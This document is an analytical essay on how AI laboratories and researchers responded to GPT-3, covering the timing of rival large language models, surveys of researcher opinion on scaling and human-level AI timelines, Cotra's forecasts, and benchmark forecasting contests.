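| Model | Developer | Announced | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters | Dense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 26 April 2021 | 11 | 200 billion | Yes |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 25 May 2021 | 12 | 204 billion | Yes |
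| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1 June 2021 | 12 | 1,750 billion | No |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 11 August 2021 | 14 | 178 billion | Yes |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 11 October 2021 | 16 | 530 billion | Yes |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 8 December 2021 | 18 | 280 billion | Yes |
| PaLM | Google | 4 April 2022 | 22 | 540 billion | Yes |
| OPT | Meta (formerly Facebook) | 3 May 2022 | 23 | 175 billion | Yes |

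Wu Dao 2.0's parameter count, by far the largest, is not comparable with the others because the model was a mixture of experts. HyperCLOVA's figure comes from Naver's announcement. The largest version described in the research paper that followed in September 2021 had 82 billion parameters.

Judging by these dates, other laboratories responded slowly, and those in China and South Korea moved before Google and DeepMind. In 2020, Branwen had been unsure about Chinese companies, seeing some interest in general AI but also a lot of easy money for surveillance and online shopping.

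### When the laboratories decided

On 26 October 2020, Branwen noted that no new dense model had passed even 17 billion parameters. That was true of published models, but DeepMind was about to train one with 280 billion parameters, or had already started.

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours (about 38 days) in November and December 2020, so training must have begun by about 23 November, within four weeks of Branwen's note. The decision to build Gopher came earlier, because DeepMind first had to collect the text, choose a design and reserve the processors. That decision may have come before the GPT-3 paper.

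Other organisations had also committed themselves well before their announcements:

| Organisation | Early sign of commitment | Announcement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Bought a supercomputer for very large models, October 2020 | May 2021 | 7 months |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Began the Wu Dao project, October 2020 | June 2021 | 8 months |
| DeepMind | Training Gopher by November 2020 | December 2021 | 13 months |
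| Meta | Training OPT by November 2021 | May 2022 | 6 months |

Three of the four were therefore at work within about six months of the GPT-3 paper, while Branwen saw no sign of a response. Only Meta was late, starting to train OPT about a year after DeepMind began training Gopher.

DeepMind did not publicly explain why it waited a year to announce Gopher. It may have waited partly because it needed time to study the model. It released Gopher together with a paper on the social risks of language models and another on a different kind of model (DeepMind, 2021). Kahn (2021) took the announcement as a sign that DeepMind wanted a larger role in language AI, where it had been less visible, though DeepMind had already been training Gopher a year earlier.

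Google's decisions are harder to date because it worked on more than one kind of large model. It published GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2020, a month after the GPT-3 paper, so it had almost certainly begun enlarging its models in this way before that paper appeared. In May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a system for conversation, without giving its size. By September its researchers were publishing experiments on the underlying model, which was dense and had 137 billion parameters. Google thus had a model almost four fifths the size of GPT-3 at least seven months before it announced PaLM. This makes it more plausible that people at Google were trying to outdo OpenAI in 2020, as Timnit Gebru told Bender.

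### Why they built them

Some developers gave reasons that had little to do with general intelligence. Naver wanted a model that was good at Korean, since GPT-3's training text was overwhelmingly English. It also did not want South Korea to depend on foreign companies. AI21 Labs sold access to Jurassic-1 in competition with OpenAI. Meta said it wanted to let researchers study the kind of model they could otherwise use only through a company's API. It built the model despite LeCun's doubts about scaling up language models.

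Nvidia had a commercial reason to encourage other companies to pursue scaling, even if its own researchers had doubts. It sells the processors that most developers use for training, and in November 2021 it introduced software to help customers build large language models, according to AIwire's *DeepMind Experimenting with Its Nascent Gopher 280 Billion Parameter Language Model* (2021).

DeepMind's motives are less clear. Gopher's developers credited GPT-3 with achieving the gains that scaling laws had predicted, so GPT-3 influenced how they justified the project. But Gopher also fits Branwen's 2020 account of DeepMind as a laboratory that enlarged designs once they seemed to work, so the project does not show that DeepMind had come to expect general intelligence from size alone.

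RETRO, the other model DeepMind announced that day, also suggests that the laboratory did not think size was all that mattered. RETRO looks up relevant passages in a large collection of text while it writes, so it does not have to store as much in its parameters. With a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters, it did about as well on one set of tests. DeepMind also had evidence that size helped with some abilities more than others. According to Kahn, Gopher approached human performance on a high school reading test but fell well short of it in common sense and mathematics.

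### Whether they would have scaled up anyway

Language models were growing quickly before GPT-3. Nvidia and Microsoft had each built the largest dense model of its time, and both were developing software to train larger ones. The Stanford report on foundation models estimated that model size was growing tenfold a year. At that rate, Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters in February 2020 would lead to 170 billion in February 2021, two months before PanGu-α. By this estimate, GPT-3 appeared about nine months early, and its rivals appeared roughly when the trend predicted they would have without it.

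But the Stanford estimate dates from 2021, so GPT-3 probably raised the growth rate. The trend also depended on companies choosing to spend more each year. *The Scaling Hypothesis* warns against assuming that people will use a resource just because it exists. Supercomputers in 1999 could have run much more capable neural networks than anyone had built, but their owners used them for other work, such as physics simulations. The essay also quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that neural networks had needed data, computation and "conviction" that the combination would work.

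The sizes of the later models are good evidence of GPT-3's influence. Four of the seven dense models in the table have between 175 and 204 billion parameters. Developers who were only following the trend or their own budgets would probably not have come so close to GPT-3's 175 billion so often. The developers of these models also chose the same basic design as GPT-3, a transformer that predicts text from left to right, although BERT and T5 had offered successful alternatives. GPT-3 had given them a size to aim for and shown that spending the money would produce a working model.

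GPT-3 probably had much less influence on Megatron-Turing NLG, whose name combines those of earlier models from Nvidia and Microsoft. It may also have had little influence on Google's first mixture-of-experts models. It is much more likely to have influenced Naver and the Beijing academy, which made their commitments five months after the GPT-3 paper.

None of these organisations tried to match OpenAI's increase in model size. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Almost two years later, PaLM, the largest dense model in the table, had only about three times as many as GPT-3. By Jones's estimates, Google could have afforded a much larger model, so it either expected less from scaling than OpenAI had or did not think a larger model was the best use of the money.

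## How far opinion had moved, measured by surveys, forecasts and publications

Surveys and dated forecasts show how common changes of opinion were better than personal accounts do, because they include people who kept their old views and so have little to tell. In the summer of 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT, most language researchers rejected a strong claim about scaling, and machine learning researchers expected human-level AI at almost the same date as they had in 2016. In the next survey, conducted after ChatGPT, the expected date was 13 years earlier.

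### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022, which Julian Michael led and Sam Bowman helped organise. Language researchers said whether they agreed with 32 statements, then estimated what share of the field would agree with each one.

One statement was a strict version of the scaling hypothesis, that larger versions of existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in language processing. Only 17% of respondents agreed or weakly agreed. On average, respondents had guessed that 47% would, their largest error in the survey.

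| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
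| Researchers should make more use of neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

The 17% figure understates how many people took large models seriously. Anyone who thought even one important problem would need a new idea had to disagree with the statement. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. At least 40% of respondents must therefore have considered these models significant steps without believing that scaling would be enough. Geoffrey Hinton had taken a similar position in October 2020, when he said that AI needed both much larger networks and new concepts.

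Half of respondents thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. GPT-3 had neither. Michael and colleagues found these results surprising because the most cited systems of the time used very little linguistics.

### Who answered the survey

The survey had 480 complete responses. Michael and colleagues kept the 327 from people who had published at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. They counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so about 5% of the target group took part.

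The sample was also measurably unrepresentative. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and researchers in China made up 3% of respondents but 9% of members. About three quarters of respondents worked at universities, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter.

These biases probably had opposite effects. Respondents in industry were less likely than academics to complain about the influence of private companies, and people who made that complaint also tended to think the field focused too much on scale. A sample with more industry researchers would therefore probably have shown more support for scaling. But 61% of American respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans, and people who thought so were more likely to believe in scaling. A sample with fewer Americans might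 therefore have lowered the 17% figure.

Random error in a sample of 327 is only about 4 percentage points either way. For the true figure to be 47%, about 49% of the people who did not answer would have had to agree, which is possible but unlikely because it is nearly three times the rate among respondents.

### Why respondents guessed wrong

Some of the 30-point gap comes from how people guess. Respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 40 to 60%, and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the middle of its range. People who are unsure tend to choose the middle range, so the average guess for a very unpopular statement will be too high. The average guess for the statement about ethics was also 47%, although only 25% of respondents agreed with it.

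Other answers suggest that respondents really did overestimate the field's enthusiasm for scaling. They underestimated support for linguistic structure and expert assumptions by 12 to 19 points. The true figures were close to half, so cautious guesses near 50% would have been more accurate. Respondents also expected their colleagues to name larger hardware and datasets as the most likely source of influential advances over the next ten years, but the most common answer, at 33%, was better problem formulation and task design.

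Michael and colleagues suggested that the popular discussion of scaling did not reflect what most researchers thought. People who expected much from larger models may have talked about them more, and companies announced new ones every few months. A researcher who followed this discussion could easily have concluded that half the field had come to share those expectations.

Gwern Branwen judged the mood more accurately in May 2022, describing scaling as a minority paradigm. The survey supports this, at least among language researchers. But Branwen's claim that the overwhelming majority had no interest in scaling is hard to reconcile with the 57% of respondents who saw large models as steps towards general intelligence.

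The survey measured opinion only once, so it cannot show whether the 17% had been 5% or 15% before GPT-3 appeared in May 2020.

### When researchers expected human-level AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and other researchers ran a series of surveys that allows comparisons over time. They asked people who had published at leading machine learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called high-level machine intelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reported the second. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues from October 2025, compared them with a third.

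| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | May and June | June to August | October |
| Where they had published | 2 conferences | The same 2 conferences | 5 conferences and a journal |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
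| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts first reported that researchers surveyed in 2022 expected human-level AI by 2059, and later corrections to the data and code moved the date to 2060. That was only a year or two sooner than researchers had expected in 2016. About fourteen months after the 2022 survey, the expected date had moved 13 years earlier.

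The dates in the table do not come from a typical respondent. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within ten years. Grace and the others fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, with the probability rising over time. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the curves of n people, the group's forecast is the average:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

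The 50% date is the year when F(t) reaches one half. Adamczewski (2024) pointed out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that other ways of fitting and combining the answers are also reasonable.

The wording of the question affected the answers even more than the method did. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked how likely human-level AI was by given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those asked in what year its probability would reach given levels put it 17 years away. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 69 years, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The dates are therefore a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, but changes in the answers to the same question are more informative.

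### Whether GPT-3 moved the forecasts

The table shows no sign that GPT-3 caused a large shift before the summer of 2022. The date for a 10% chance, which should respond most to a feeling that AI might arrive soon, was four years later in the 2022 forecasts than in those of 2016. The date for occupations was 28 years later. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 narrower tasks with those of 2016 and found that 15 had moved later.

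*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers just before GPT-3, in September and October 2019, with a few more responses in March 2020. The 50% date was again 2060, but under an easier definition that required machines to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. Under the stricter definition, researchers in 2019 might have given a later date, and GPT-3 could then have helped bring it forward to 2060 by 2022.

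Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people who had also answered in 2016 the stricter question. The group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, which fits this possibility, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

The 2019 survey also shows that expectations about AI writing had changed before GPT-3. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, but in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought recent progress with transformers, such as BERT, might explain the change.

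An average can also stay stable while the people answering change. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors in 2016, and AI Impacts contacted 4,271 in 2022, after setting aside some of that year's authors for another survey. Many of the 2022 respondents had probably entered the field after 2016, so the surveys cannot show how many individuals changed their minds.

The change in 2023 was too large for the new sample to explain. Grace and colleagues had added four publication venues, but the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

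The surveys do not isolate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, because GPT-4, several rival models and two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI also came out between them. Researchers may have responded to what the new models could do, to the public excitement, or to both.

### What researchers thought had driven progress

A forecast date is only an indirect measure of belief in scaling. Someone could expect human-level AI soon because of new algorithms, or expect scaling to work but take 50 years. In 2022 AI Impacts also asked, more directly, how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade or so if one ingredient had been in shorter supply.

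| What would have been different | Median estimate of progress lost |
|---|---|
| Computing costs fell to a fifth instead of a twentieth | 60% |
| Half as much work on training datasets | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 35% |
| Half as much effort by researchers | 25% |

Researchers thought cheaper computing had contributed most to recent progress, and algorithms almost as much. This fits neither the caricature of a field that ignored computing power nor the belief that size alone explained the progress.

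In the preprint of the later study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that computing still ranked first in 2023, while algorithms had dropped to the bottom alongside researchers' effort. This might mean that more people had come to believe in scale. But the estimates for the five ingredients were fairly close together, and the large number of 0% and 100% answers suggested that some people had misunderstood the question.

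### Metaculus and Cotra's forecasts

Forecasters who followed AI closely changed their views more. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. These figures show that views kept shifting after ChatGPT, but they start too late to show the reaction to GPT-3 in mid-2020.

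Ajeya Cotra's forecasts cover that period better. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and studied when transformative AI would arrive. In the 2021 AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. It would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

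Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain performs and used that as a guide to how large a transformative model would have to be. She then used scaling laws to estimate the cost of training it, and projected when somebody would be able and willing to pay. In *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander gave her report's results as a 10% chance of such a model by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

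She wrote most of the report between May 2019 and July 2020 and published it in September 2020, so she had seen GPT-3 before finishing. But she already took scaling seriously before GPT-3. Her model assumed an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would produce transformative AI if developers used a large but not astronomical amount of computation.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. That tripled the odds, from 0.18 to 0.54, so she treated what she had seen and thought about since 2020 as three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it does not.

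Her main reason was that she had changed her mind about what transformative AI had to do. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then speed up everything else. She also no longer thought that the first such systems would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made kinds of training that needed less compute look more promising.

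Several of her other reasons concerned money and hardware. She expected profitable AI products to attract more investment, so spending and research might grow faster than past trends suggested. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020.

The continued success of larger models came further down her list. She had already expected deep learning to keep improving between 2020 and 2022, so the fact that it did made her only modestly more confident. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, which moved her a little further towards expecting transformative AI sooner. She also had reasons to expect it later, but thought they were much weaker. Language models had taken longer than she expected to become popular commercial products, such as assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping. The 2022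 revision of the scaling laws by Hoffmann and others also implied that a model of a given size would need more training data than she had assumed.

Cotra described the change in her forecast as gradual, not a response to any one event. It came before ChatGPT, in the same summer that AI Impacts found almost no change in machine learning researchers' forecasts since 2016. Cotra's forecast moved by ten years in two years, while the researchers' moved by one or two years in six. The two forecasts used different definitions, so their dates are not directly comparable.

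### The contest on the MATH benchmark

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, commissioned a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks, including MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters' median prediction for 2025 was 52%.

Steinhardt found this surprisingly high, and wrote in August 2021 that he was not sure the top of his own range would have included 50%. He had worried that the MATH dataset was too hard to be useful, and at least one person had told his group that it was pointless because it was so far beyond the models of the time.

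By the summer of 2022 a Google model had scored 50.3% on the mathematics benchmark, about three years ahead of the forecast. Forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. They had expected the best score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress in mathematics as much faster than predicted. In a later review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he wrote that the first year's results had fallen in the far right tail of the forecasts, and that he and the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress.

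The forecasters may not have tried very hard, because the prizes were small. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000 for four yearly questions and 60 to 70 participants, or about $19 per person per question. But small prizes do not explain why Steinhardt, who knew the subject and had helped create the benchmark, expected even less progress than they did.

These forecasts came more than a year after GPT-3, so the forecasters had had plenty of time to absorb its lesson. They expected rapid progress, predicting that the score would increase more than sevenfold in four years, and were wrong mainly about how soon this would happen. According to one contemporary analysis, the successful systems combined huge amounts of computation with fairly simple and mostly familiar techniques, the kind of progress that advocates of scaling had predicted in general terms.

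By 2025 the best models were solving over 97% of a 500-problem subset of MATH. Forecasters did better that year on several newer benchmarks. The main exception was Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had made the same mistake people made about MATH in 2021, arguing from how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend.

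### Papers about large language models

Publication counts measure what researchers worked on, which may differ from what they believed. Researchers may cite GPT-3 because they want to beat it with a smaller model, as Schick and Schütze did in September 2020. Still, if opinion across the field had changed suddenly, the number of papers should have risen suddenly too.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Bibliometric Review of Large Language Models Research from 2017 to 2023*, analysed more than 5,000 publications, an average of about 800 a year. *Summary of ChatGPT-Related Research* (2023) counted 194 papers mentioning ChatGPT on arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, by 1 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. That is a rate of almost 600 papers a year mentioning one product in one archive.

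This comparison is rough because the two studies searched different collections and the first average hides any growth between 2017 and 2023. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) warned that counts from a single archive can favour some fields and topics over others. Ambiguous search terms also make counts less reliable. *ChatGPT in the Age of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) counted titles containing "LLM" as far back as 2013, but "LLM" is also the usual abbreviation for a master's degree in law.

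In January 2023, more than two and a half years after the GPT-3 paper, fewer than 2% of new papers in a large collection of AI research mentioned large language models in their title or abstract. By late March, 6% mentioned a single product, ChatGPT.

The January figure probably understates GPT-3's effect on research, because many papers on related subjects used other terms, such as "pre-trained language model" or the name of a particular model. Almost half of language-processing papers cited BERT in 2021, so language models were already central to that field. But the study of very large ones under the name "large language models" had not yet spread across AI research.

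Mentions of ChatGPT levelled off by the summer of 2023, but interest in large language models continued. Of the 40 most influential AI papers of that year up to September, 27 mentioned them. By then, researchers had many such models to study, including some that laboratories had begun building within months of GPT-3.

The difference in timing also reflects access. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free from its first day, but researchers who wanted to study GPT-3 in 2020 often could not get access to it, so a low number of papers does not prove a lack of interest.

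### Hindsight

Most personal recollections of GPT-3 date from after ChatGPT's release, so they may exaggerate both GPT-3's impact and the opposition to it. The 2022 surveys avoid this problem because respondents answered before they knew ChatGPT was coming.

In 2022, language researchers guessed wrongly what their colleagues thought about scaling, which is a reason to doubt some recollections of how GPT-3 was received. Someone who recalls years later that everyone was impressed by it, or that everyone dismissed it, may accurately remember an impression that was wrong at the time.

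Written forecasts have an advantage because their writers cannot quietly improve them afterwards. Steinhardt's surprise at the 52% prediction is on record, so he could not later claim to have expected the result. But public forecasters face other pressures. Cotra admitted in 2022 that a large revision would make her earlier judgement look worse, which gave her a reason to revise her forecast too little. She also noted that most of her friends expected transformative AI soon, and that for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.
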